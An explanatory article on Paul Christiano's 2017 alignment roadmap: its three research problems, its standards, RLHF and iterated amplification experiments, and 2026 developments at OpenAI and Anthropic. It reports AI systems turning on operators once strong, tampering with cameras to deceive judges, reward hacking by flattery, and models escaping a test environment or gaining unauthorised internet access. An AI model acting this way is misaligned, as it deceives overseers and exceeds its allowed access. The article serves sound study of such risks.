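# Paul Christiano's "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment": the 2017 research roadmap and what came of it

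## What did the 2017 essay propose?

*Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017) is an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about the research needed to build very capable AI systems that do what their operators intend. He names three research problems. Reward learning means learning a system's training objective from people instead of writing it by hand. "Deliberation and amplification" means going beyond human performance while keeping the system aligned with human preferences. Reliability means getting acceptable behaviour in the worst case, including in situations unlike those in the system's training. Christiano also asks that any solution be secure, competitive and scalable, meaning that it should hold up in a hostile environment, require few extra resources compared with building AI without it, and keep working as the underlying learning systems improve.

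Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *Paul Christiano* (2026). He has since returned to ARC as executive director. In September 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board.

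Christiano did not yet have this standing in February 2017. OpenAI's *Team update*, a staff notice that appears to date from January of that year, lists him among seven former interns who had just joined the 45-person laboratory full-time. He finished his doctorate in learning theory that year and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Daniel Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast.

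Christiano published the essay on his blog, ai-alignment.com, on 6 February 2017. In January 2019 he republished it on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, as the opening post in part four of a series on iterated amplification, his proposal for improving an AI system and the people who supervise it together, in repeated rounds. In the 2017 essay, iterated amplification was one candidate approach to one of the three problems. The 2019 introductory note presents the essay as an account of the "black boxes" inside iterated amplification, the parts that research still had to fill in. The 2019 version also has an added remark that revises the list of approaches to reliability. In both versions, Christiano claims no novelty for the ideas and describes his contribution as collecting them.

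### Known methods as the starting point

The argument rests on a simple picture of machine learning. A developer starts with a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, and an objective, a rule for scoring what the model does. Training gradually adjusts these values to raise the score. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward that follows from the system's actions. For example, a program learning a video game tries out moves, and training makes the moves that led to more points more likely. The result is a policy, the rule the system uses to turn what it observes into actions or answers. The training distribution is the range of situations the developer trains the system on and how often each kind comes up.

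Christiano had explained why powerful AI might fit that picture three months earlier, in a post of 19 November 2016 called "Prosaic AI alignment". By "prosaic" AGI (artificial general intelligence) he meant a system that can replicate human behaviour but involves no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. It would come from existing kinds of learning algorithm, with much more computing power and data. He put the chance of this at more than 10 percent, which he considered high enough to take seriously. Developers would probably train such a system by reinforcement learning, but nobody knew how to use that method to make a system carry out human wishes rather than maximize an easily calculated number. His example was a company that software runs for maximum profit. Its shareholders benefit as long as they control the hardware and the law can restrain the company, but both conditions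 fail once such companies are stronger than their owners and the police.

Christiano argued against the view that it was too early to work on alignment and that researchers should wait to see what powerful AI looked like. He said that existing alignment proposals hardly depended on details such as the layout of the network. He also argued that waiting could bring only a limited gain. In the extreme case, every possible design needs an entirely different alignment method, and the likeliest design has probability p. A researcher who works on that design now has a chance p of doing useful work, so knowing the design in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p, which is four if p is one in four. He thought the details most likely to matter were large architectural choices, and there were not very many of these, so the factor would not be huge. He weighed this against the value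 of starting early. He guessed that an hour of alignment research was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later, and known methods were also most likely to be the ones in use if AI arrived early.

Some researchers disagreed more fundamentally, particularly those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the mathematical foundations of AI alignment. They thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano did not think anyone had anything close to a rigorous argument for infeasibility. He added that if MIRI's researchers were right, it was important to find out early, because the world would then have to rely on coordination between AI developers.

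Christiano already preferred existing techniques before 2016. His earlier roadmap, *Research directions in AI control*, aims for scalable methods for existing AI systems, with as little speculation about future developments as possible. In a 2026 retrospective also titled *Prosaic AI alignment*, Morgan S calls the 2016 post a foundational text and its outlook more or less the standard one in the field, "even if people forgot the original arguments".

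### What Christiano means by alignment

Christiano uses "alignment" more narrowly than many other writers. In April 2018, a year after the essay, he defined an AI system as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. If an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, when the employer actually prefers oranges, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. Better information would make it more useful but not more aligned. Locking an AI system in a secure box does not count as alignment either, because the system's preferences may still differ from its operator's.

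Christiano admitted that the definition was very imprecise. It is unclear what it means for a machine to "try" to do something, and it seemed wrong to him to say that a system tries to achieve whatever objective it was trained on. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but it would be a mistake to say that reproductive success is what people are trying to achieve. An AI system could likewise end up pursuing something other than its training objective, and much of the difficulty of reliability comes from that possibility.

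The narrow usage also took time to settle. Christiano had earlier used the term "AI control", which was also his blog's name, as the site's page *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* records. *AI alignment topics*, his undated list of projects he hoped to see funded, defines alignment much more broadly, as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". Critics of the narrow definition worried that a system that sincerely wants to help might still persuade its users of false moral beliefs, or give them power faster than their judgement can keep up. Under the 2018 definition these are failures of competence, and the critics feared that people would therefore treat them as less urgent. Christiano conceded that a definition is a bad way to settle priorities, but he still wanted a separate word for the problem of motive.

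### Why there are three problems

In a single-step task, a policy π responds to a situation x with an action π(x) and receives a reward R(x, π(x)). Training searches for a policy that maximizes the average of R over situations from the training distribution. The three problems correspond to three ways, among possible others, that this average can be high while the behaviour is bad: R may measure the wrong thing, the people who supply R may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, or the average may not reflect what happens in situations that are rare or missing in training.

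Reward learning deals with an objective R that measures the wrong thing. Christiano notes that a developer could already write an objective for an agent that runs a profit-maximising company, although the agents of the day were too weak to do much with it. Goals such as maintaining law and order or helping people understand their own values are harder to specify, because they are vague or take decades to play out, and a clever agent can exploit any simple stand-in for them. Here he worries more about society as a whole than about a single faulty machine. If AI is very good at whatever people can measure and poor at the rest, the world may grow more sophisticated while "completely alien values" drive it. He therefore wants systems to learn complex objectives from how people behave or which results they say they prefer.

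When human judgement is the standard of quality, it is hard to train a system whose judgement is better than ours. Christiano calls this the problem of deliberation and amplification, and his example is urban planning. Developers could train a system to produce city plans that sound good to people, which would give it roughly human-level judgement about cities. He finds it "completely unclear" how they could train a system with better judgement without spending billions of dollars to build what it suggests and reporting back which ideas worked. Further training on human approval would only make the plans superhumanly good at sounding good.

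Christiano rejects stopping at the human level because it would give up an enormous amount of value and would last only while everyone with access to AI agreed to hold back.

Reliability remains a problem even with a perfect R. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and a policy earns 1 everywhere except in one situation in a million, where it does something disastrous and earns 0. Its average reward is 0.999999, so training has almost nothing left to correct. A much larger penalty for disasters helps little if none occur during training. Situations outside the training distribution don't enter the average at all, and Christiano expects these to be common because deploying powerful systems changes the world in ways nobody can simulate beforehand. He counts the "treacherous turn" as a special case, in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its operators once it is strong enough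 to get away with it. He also points out that deployed AI systems are connected and face the same world, so a change that causes one to fail may cause many to fail together.

### How the problems depend on each other

Learning from human feedback requires an overseer, someone who judges the system's behaviour during training. Christiano says in passing that the overseer could be a person with AI assistance, and eventually just an AI system that is already aligned with human interests. That remark connects reward learning to amplification. If a person working with several copies of an AI system can judge city plans better than the person could alone, the group's judgements can serve as rewards for training a system that plans better than any human, and copies of the new system can assist in the next round. Amplification therefore lets reward learning go beyond what people can evaluate unaided.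 It still needs to be combined with a training method, because the group is slow and expensive, and developers have to turn its judgement into a system that people can use.

Reliability also depends on the overseer. One approach Christiano lists is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and then train the system on those inputs. Someone has to recognise the bad behaviour, and when the system's actions are too complicated for an unaided person to follow, only a stronger overseer can do that. Amplification is supposed to supply one. The overseer also depends on reliability, because an amplified group consists largely of AI systems. If those systems misbehave on rare inputs, the group's judgments about such inputs are unreliable, and the next system learns from those judgments.

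Even an excellent overseer can judge only the behaviour it sees, so amplification does not solve the problem of reliability. A commenter on the republished essay wrote that even if researchers solved every problem they were then working on in adversarial training, interpretability and verification, he did not see how that would make an agent trained by iterated amplification robust.

### How Christiano ranked them

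Christiano compared the problems by how close they were to a solution and by how many people were working on them, and the two comparisons gave different orders.

Christiano thought reward learning was the closest to working, well ahead of anything available for reliability, although no method was yet competitive, scalable or secure. It had received little attention but was quickly becoming popular, and he was working on a project in the area himself. He called reliability well understood, widely recognised and really hard, but still considered it neglected because machine-learning researchers mostly worked on raising performance. He would not guess how hard the problem of deliberation and amplification was or how far off a solution might be. He described that field as "almost completely empty" and expected it to stay that way until someone stated the problem more clearly or gave a convincing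 demonstration. He thought it might be easier in the short term to study the question in human behaviour than in AI systems.

Christiano thought a shortage of time and labour, not ideas, was holding alignment research back, so funders could achieve a lot by supporting existing programmes. He also advised them not to assume that a problem will get solved because somebody is working on it.

Most of the essay concerns research that would feed directly into working systems, but near the end Christiano also asks for theoretical work on better concepts for reasoning about optimisation, security, selection and the pursuit of goals. He found it plausible that developers would build acceptable systems with existing concepts, but he thought it would take significant conceptual progress to show convincingly that those systems were acceptable. That progress might also point to different approaches. He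 had no strong view on which kind of work was more valuable and expected the two to attract different people.

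## Must an alignment method be secure, competitive and scalable?

Christiano proposes the three standards as targets for research, and does not say that disaster will follow unless somebody finds a method that meets them all. He wants researchers to try to meet the full standards rather than quietly accept milder ones, and to weaken them only after understanding why the full versions can't be met. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* he calls most research programmes very unlikely to meet the standards, which is why his lists of promising approaches are so short.

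### What each standard demands

A method is secure if it works acceptably even when an adversary has influence over the system's environment. Christiano doesn't expect a secure system to perform well on every possible input, since no learning system does, but he hopes it will never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people. Suppose someone feeds forged invoices to an AI system that handles a company's payments. Paying them would be an ordinary mistake. It would be a malign failure if an oddly worded invoice caused the system to drain the company's accounts and hide the evidence, because the system would be using its abilities against its operator. The standard forbids only malign failures, and only while people keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. Good test results can't establish that a system meets this standard, because testers see only a sample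 of inputs and an adversary can search for one they missed. Christiano therefore wants argument and analysis as well as experiments.

A method is competitive if the aligned system is as efficient and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any means. Christiano remarks that developers can easily avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead. The question is how much they have to give up for safety, which researchers often call the alignment tax. A competitive method needs little extra data or computation and no special engineering for each area of use. It also leaves developers free to use any technique, so a proposal isn't competitive if it is safe only when nobody uses some powerful kind of training.

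Christiano makes the cost criterion more precise. Let R be the total resources that go into AI systems and C(R) the part that goes to alignment, including both research and the extra cost of running the systems. The method succeeds if C(R)/R falls towards zero as the systems grow more powerful. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment takes the square root of R. It would then take 10 units out of 100, or 10 percent, but 100 units out of 10,000, or 1 percent. If alignment always took 10 percent, the method would fail the test, even if 10 percent seemed affordable.

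The criterion concerns only the long run, so it doesn't always match what matters in practice. An overhead of R<sup>0.99</sup> passes, although its share falls only from about 95 to 91 percent over the same range and no company in a race would accept that, while a constant overhead of 1 percent fails, although hardly anyone would notice it. By 2021 Christiano was putting the question more practically. He wrote that even if researchers could argue that alignment makes training harder only by a bounded factor, it would matter a great deal whether the factor was 1.01 or 101, and they would have to measure it.

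A method is scalable if it works just as well when more data, faster computers or better algorithms make the underlying learning much more powerful. Christiano thinks this probably rules out having engineers write the reward function by hand, since a fixed reward is likely to fail once the agent becomes sophisticated enough. He also expects it to rule out methods that depend on engineers writing down detailed starting assumptions about human values.

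### Why aim so high

Christiano's main reason for all three standards is that people tend to judge plans for an uncertain future too leniently. They decide that a half-convincing method will probably be OK, and turn out to be wrong. That mistake is harder to make when they have to give an actual argument that the method works. For example, a proposal that forbids developers some technique is clearly not competitive in general, but nobody can say how large the handicap will be, because that depends on how useful the technique becomes. Similarly, a researcher may see that a method will break down at some level of capability without being able to say which.

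He applies this to the hope that alignment will get easier once researchers have more computing power. Anyone who believes that should be able to explain how the extra computing power will help, and a precise enough explanation would itself be a scalable proposal.

In 2021 Christiano described a way of working that follows from this. He thinks of a training method that might produce an aligned system, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the method instead produces a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he can, he looks for another method, even if he is unsure that the story would ever happen. In one story, a system predicts what its cameras will show and picks the plan whose predicted footage people like best. If the system understands the world better than the people judging the footage, it may find a plan that tampers with the cameras so that they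 show something pleasing but false. He didn't know if or when this would happen, but nothing in the story contradicted what he knew about the world, so he concluded that human feedback alone could not handle the worst case. Working this way is quick because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm can fail than to find out how it behaves in practice.

This makes the standards a good discipline for researchers, but it does not show that a method that fails one of them will go wrong in use. Showing that requires claims about the world, and Christiano makes several.

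Christiano argues that alignment methods should be secure because the world contains real adversaries. He worries less about human attackers than about a future in which launching an attack takes only money, and attackers can earn that money by attacking. Insecure software does limited damage while machines handle modest sums under human supervision, but the stakes are different when machines have primary responsibility for enforcing the law. And if almost all software comes to rely on insecure machine learning, programmers will struggle to write any secure software.

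Competitiveness matters because, if making systems safe makes them less efficient, whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will by default build the most efficient systems. Governments could require everyone to build safe systems, but Christiano thought such rules would be hard to enforce within a country and harder between countries, since a less prudent rival might overtake a country that held its industry back. He expected society to accept some loss of efficiency, but wanted researchers to make it as small as possible so that agreement on safety rules would be easier to reach.

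Scalability matters in large part because AI systems may come to do AI research. Capabilities might then change so fast that developers have no time to repair their alignment methods after each improvement. At a slower pace, developers could keep making repairs, but the extra work would make the methods less competitive. Christiano would accept this if the repairs took little work compared with improving capabilities, though he thought people could easily be too optimistic about that as well.

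### Could the standards be unnecessary?

The commenter who doubted that existing research would make an amplified agent robust was also torn about the standards, which seemed very difficult to satisfy and not strictly necessary for a good outcome. Christiano plans to aim for something sufficient and relax it only if he meets a fundamental obstacle, but the commenter thought the standards might be impossible to satisfy without anyone ever finding that out. Researchers might spend several years trying to build a system they can know to be robust, and never succeed or discover why. If ordinarily trained systems turned out to be robust enough never to fail catastrophically, most of the researchers' work would have been useless.

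A system's worst performance can't be better than its average performance, so a system that is acceptable in its worst case is also acceptable on average, but the reverse doesn't follow. People need something in between, a system that causes no catastrophe in any situation that actually comes up. A worst-case guarantee would provide that, but it may not be necessary, because ordinary training and some luck might be enough.

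Christiano had expected the complaint that he was asking too much, and he replied in the essay that it is very hard to say in advance what is possible, that he saw no fundamental obstruction yet, and that slightly weaker goals might be enough if the full ones couldn't be met. If there was an obstruction, he wanted to understand it in detail, so that researchers could concentrate on the key difficulty and society could build institutions to cope with the limits of its methods. This is a good reply to someone who says the standards are impossible, but it doesn't address the commenter's worry that researchers would find neither a method nor an obstruction.

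Christiano came closer to meeting it in 2021, when he put his chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. If he failed, he thought he would probably identify simple "hard cases" in which misalignment seems inevitable, and he counted that as a second kind of victory. His confidence came partly from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where researchers surprisingly often either solve a problem or get a clear picture of why they can't. He acknowledged that the comparison is weakened by how imprecisely the alignment problem is stated, which he considered extreme, and he called feasibility one of his biggest concerns about his approach. He also thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted people to do both kinds of work in parallel.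 He thereby conceded a good deal to the commenter, who in turn gave limited weight to the idea that conceptual work would get nowhere, since it had sometimes been very important.

An alignment researcher writing on the Alignment Forum separated several reasons for assuming the worst, which people tend to confuse. The most compelling applies when something is actively searching for flaws. If an unaligned AI system proposes plans and ten smart people check them for hidden dangers, the system will probably find a danger that they miss, even if only a small fraction of possible plans are dangerous. Another reason is convenience. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although this is seldom true, because a scheme that survives the assumption also works in easier conditions. Objecting that the scenario is far-fetched does not rebut either reason.

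The objection does apply to people who treat the training process itself as an enemy. Training may well produce a misaligned system if most of the systems it can reach are misaligned, but it isn't searching for the worst of them. If half were aligned, the chance of a good result would be about half, so it makes sense to estimate that fraction. The researcher admitted to confusing these two kinds of argument until the day before writing the post.

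Christiano's case mostly holds up under this sorting. His adversaries do search for flaws, and his request for methods that work even when "nature itself is behaving adversarially" makes sense as a cryptographer's simplifying assumption. But that assumption is useful only if the problem remains solvable under it. A commenter on the post expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible, and thought that many assumptions grounded in experiments would hold all the way to AGI. Christiano's narrow definition of security avoids part of this difficulty. No system can predict well in every conceivable world, but a system may not need good predictions to refrain from attacking its operators.

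### Christiano's warnings in 2026

In 2017, rapid automated research was one possibility among several. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, treated it as a near-term danger. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three, and described these numbers as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a precise model. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months; he thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He wrote that in the six months after full automation, the field could make more algorithmic progress than in the near-decade since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Developers were also training agents by reinforcement learning to maximize reward,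 and recent incidents suggested to him that this could in practice lead agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence.

In November he told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nothing slowed development. The first remark does not necessarily mean that his estimate had risen steeply from September's 4 percent, because he was choosing between 1 and 10 percent, and 4 is closer to 10 by ratio.

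According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving their successors. In the essay, Christiano asked for scalable methods with such a period in mind, but by Patel's account developers may enter it without a scalable method.

The security standard's condition that people control the hardware and the training can't be taken for granted either. Christiano told Patel that security at the leading laboratories was too weak. If a developer built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, the system or the techniques behind it might leak or be stolen. The systems themselves can also threaten containment. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company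 that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Christiano has shifted his emphasis from reducing the need for coordination to asking for it. In his September statement, he says that domestic and international coordination would be necessary to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said that developers should probably slow down immediately, until they have the means to slow down later, as Gibbs reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026). For him this meant "not training GPT-7", and he did not ask anyone to abandon AI. He thought it would be especially dangerous if the United States concluded that further development was unsafe after an adversary had already obtained the technology. Policymakers would then have to either press on or stop while the other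 country continued.

### Can one developer bear the cost alone?

Christiano wrote in 2017 that developers "can't unilaterally use uncompetitive alignment techniques". In 2026 OpenAI twice accepted a substantial burden on its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. The pause followed the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. OpenAI wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that its new monitoring needed roughly 20 percent as much computing as the models being monitored.

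The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as the company's head of safety systems put it in Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

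During this pause the company also moved towards Christiano's view that developers should argue for safety and not merely observe it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

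Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August. Days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios. In November, however, it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), by StanislavKrym, quotes the announcement, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

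A developer can therefore accept some loss alone, at least for a few weeks. In his statement, Christiano says the leading companies have a lot of power to improve matters unilaterally, including by slowing down. But a pause is a one-time loss, while an uncompetitive alignment method would burden every system its developer built. Monitoring is closer to that kind of burden. If its overhead stays at 20 percent as models grow, it fails the essay's test, although that figure is a share of the monitored computing, not of everything OpenAI spends.

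The pauses may also have helped OpenAI keep researchers. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued to Axios that more of them would have left without a pause. He expected market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment internally to determine how long such efforts last. At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, as Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). On 30 November OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for AI legislation. Companies that could easily pause or adopt safety standards alone would have less need of common rules, though a company may also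 want rules for its rivals' sake.

The delays were short compared with Christiano's earlier guesses. In a December 2022 discussion, he guessed that concern about risk would cause three to six months of delay if the dangers looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in his median scenario for things going badly. The pauses with announced lengths lasted from eleven days to six weeks or more, although OpenAI's total delay is hard to measure because of its suspended run.

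Some people think that even years would not be enough for one country acting alone. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI development might unfold, replied to Amodei in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Amodei had called a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and the United States to seek an international deal. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China.

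## Can people train AI on work they cannot judge themselves?

*Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* names two approaches to reward learning. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers the goals that would explain people's behaviour. In learning from human feedback, people tell the program which behaviour or results they prefer.

Inferring goals from behaviour requires assumptions about how they are related. A driver who passes her exit may prefer the longer route, or she may have been daydreaming. A program can't distinguish these cases without assumptions about what drivers want and how they make mistakes. Christiano wrote that existing programs either worked only in very restricted settings or used such simple models of human rationality that they ended up trying to copy people exactly. Asking people avoids some of these difficulties, but their answers are expensive and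 may rest on too little information. For example, someone judging a painting may prefer original work but can't easily check whether the painting is derivative.

Christiano's own project on human feedback appeared four months after the essay. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them the score. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one they preferred. From these choices a neural network, the reward model, learned to assign a reward to each moment of behaviour. If the rewards in the two clips add up to R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub>, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with probability

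P(first preferred) = exp(R<sub>1</sub>) / (exp(R<sub>1</sub>) + exp(R<sub>2</sub>)).

With R<sub>1</sub> = 2 and R<sub>2</sub> = 1, this gives about 73 percent. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the figure to about 71 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices.

Meanwhile, ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to score well on the reward model, and people compare new clips of the policy's latest behaviour. These new comparisons stop the policy from exploiting weaknesses in an outdated reward model. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the policy's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

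This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to train language models on work that no program can check, often with AI systems replacing the human raters, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how reward hacking still limits the method, as policies learn over long training runs to exploit systematic errors in the ratings, for example by flattering or misleading users.

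### How iterated amplification works

It is much harder to judge whether a city plan will work than whether a robot has landed a backflip. Christiano also considered using inverse reinforcement learning for tasks that are hard to judge. A program might infer people's underlying preferences and then satisfy them with superhuman intelligence, or it might learn from the steps people take when they think and predict what they would conclude with more time. He thought the first approach was much more ambitious than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. His main proposal was iterated amplification, in which people judge hard questions with the help of the system they are training.

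Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, built a small version of it. A human expert H works with a model X, which starts out giving random answers. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H receives a question and breaks it into subquestions. Copies of X answer them, H combines the answers into a final one, and the program records every decision H makes.
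2. A second model, H′, trains on these records to imitate H.
3. H′ takes over H's role and answers many more questions with the help of X.
4. X trains to give directly the answers that H′ and the copies of X reached together.

H′ is used to save human effort, since it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. The fourth process, distillation, turns the work of a slow group into a single fast model, X. Copies of the improved X then make the group better, which gives X a better target to imitate.

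One test task involved permutations, which are fixed ways of rearranging items, such as a shuffle that always moves the card in position 3 to position 5. The task was to find where a card ends up after several identical shuffles. For five shuffles, H asks X where the card goes after two, asks where a card starting from that position goes after two more, and then looks up the effect of the last shuffle. If successive shuffles take a card from position 3 to 5, 2, 6, 1 and then 4, X should answer "2" to the first subquestion and "1" to the second, and the lookup gives 4.

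At the start, X can't answer either subquestion. But H can work out the result of two shuffles without help by looking up one shuffle twice, and X soon learns to copy those answers. The group can then handle four or five shuffles, and X learns those answers too. This continues up to 63 shuffles. Once trained, X doesn't have to follow H's steps and may find a quite different way to get the answer.

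The other four tasks involved evaluating chains of formulas, adding up values that match a pattern, and finding routes or connections in networks. X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while iterated amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits questions. Iterated amplification used about twice as much computation per question, because the group had to produce the answers that X trained on. A method that always needed twice the computation would fail the essay's long-run test of competitiveness, but the experiment was too small to show whether the doubling would persist.

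Christiano and colleagues wrote a program to play H, so no human took part. They acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real questions. The experiment does show that training can remain stable when a model learns from a group made up mostly of its own copies, if somebody already knows how to divide the task.

They thought people could probably do this, and gave the example of comparing two designs for a transit system. One copy of X could estimate construction costs from similar projects while others checked which neighbourhoods each design serves or looked for risks. A person would then weigh the answers, which would also teach X what people value. The division of labour doesn't have to be efficient. Even if ten copies together do only 10 percent better than one, X can still learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, and they don't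 have to deal with office politics.

### Does a group of aligned agents stay aligned?

The essay also asks whether a group would keep the preferences of its members. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his approach, gives an example of how a group might fail to do so. A company wants more revenue from YouTube. One group of agents suggests increasing views, and another group pursues that subgoal without knowing its purpose and counts every view three times. Every agent is trying to help, but the result is useless to the company. An unusual input, such as a strangely compelling argument, might also make a whole group behave unpredictably.

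The proposed safeguard is supervision by a stronger overseer. Distillation produces a model that is better than its predecessor but weaker than the amplified group, so the group should be able to examine the new model's reasons for its actions. These examinations take a lot of work, so the group would do them at random and punish deception severely. The safeguard works only if the model's explanations match its actual reasoning. According to the FAQ, nothing guarantees this, and whether amplification preserves alignment is an open question.

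Even occasional failures would add up. If ten agents contribute to an answer and each has a 1 percent chance of ruining it, the answer goes wrong almost 10 percent of the time, and a model trained on such answers starts the next round with that error rate. In October 2016 Christiano proposed a remedy called "reliability amplification", in which three agents discuss a question, each propose an action, and vote on which proposals are acceptable.

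Suppose each of three copies gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8<sup>3</sup> = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right about 90 percent of the time. Taking the majority answer from three such groups raises this to about 97 percent.

Copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors, because they learned from the same data. If a question misleads all of them in the same way, three votes contain no more information than one. Even if their errors were independent, voting would lower the chance of a correct answer from 20 percent to about 10 percent on a question that each of three copies has only a 20 percent chance of getting right. Christiano treated inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, which he called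 "security amplification".

He also pointed out that open-ended questions are harder to vote on than factual ones. If there are 99 good plans and one bad one, and agents with different good plans can't recognise each other's plans as good, voting can't reduce the error rate below 1 percent. The agents also need to be about equally capable, since a malicious agent that is much smarter than the others could persuade them.

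Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a more basic objection in 2018. He argued that an agent's good intentions affect only what the agent understands. If thousands of agents each handle a fragment of a problem, there may be none that understands the overall plan, and then no agent's good intentions can guide it. He compared this to the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. If the replies include an order for a meal, the person's taste in food cannot influence the order, because the person doesn't understand it.

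Yudkowsky's test case was a series of agents who each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra, and who must together invent an advanced, calculus-based method for training neural networks. He didn't see how they could do this unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of some larger intelligence. He also doubted that imitating humans would keep the system safe, because an imitation accurate enough to preserve their good character might itself require a superintelligence.

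Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment came from specific optimisation pressures, such as searching for whatever wins people's approval. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add ability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that a group of aligned agents could still carry out a harmful search, which would leave the original problem unsolved. He didn't expect perfect imitation, and was counting on overseers who could detect hidden side effects and on separate work to prevent rare failures. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

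This leaves open whether the agents in Yudkowsky's example would succeed, but it narrows the dispute to how far people can divide up intellectual work without anyone needing to understand the whole. Christiano hoped to settle that question by experiment.

### Trying it with people and books

The 2019 republication of the essay describes Ought, a nonprofit that studied this question, as reasonably likely to make significant progress. Ought used the term "factored cognition" for solving a problem through small, separate pieces of thinking. In an experiment by Ought (2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined them. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how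 likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the best settings for combining judgements accepted 11 of 49 claims, and 10 of these were true. But they also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, and Ought chose these settings after seeing the results. Other reasonable settings lowered overall accuracy from 69 percent to between 55 and 59 percent, because judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

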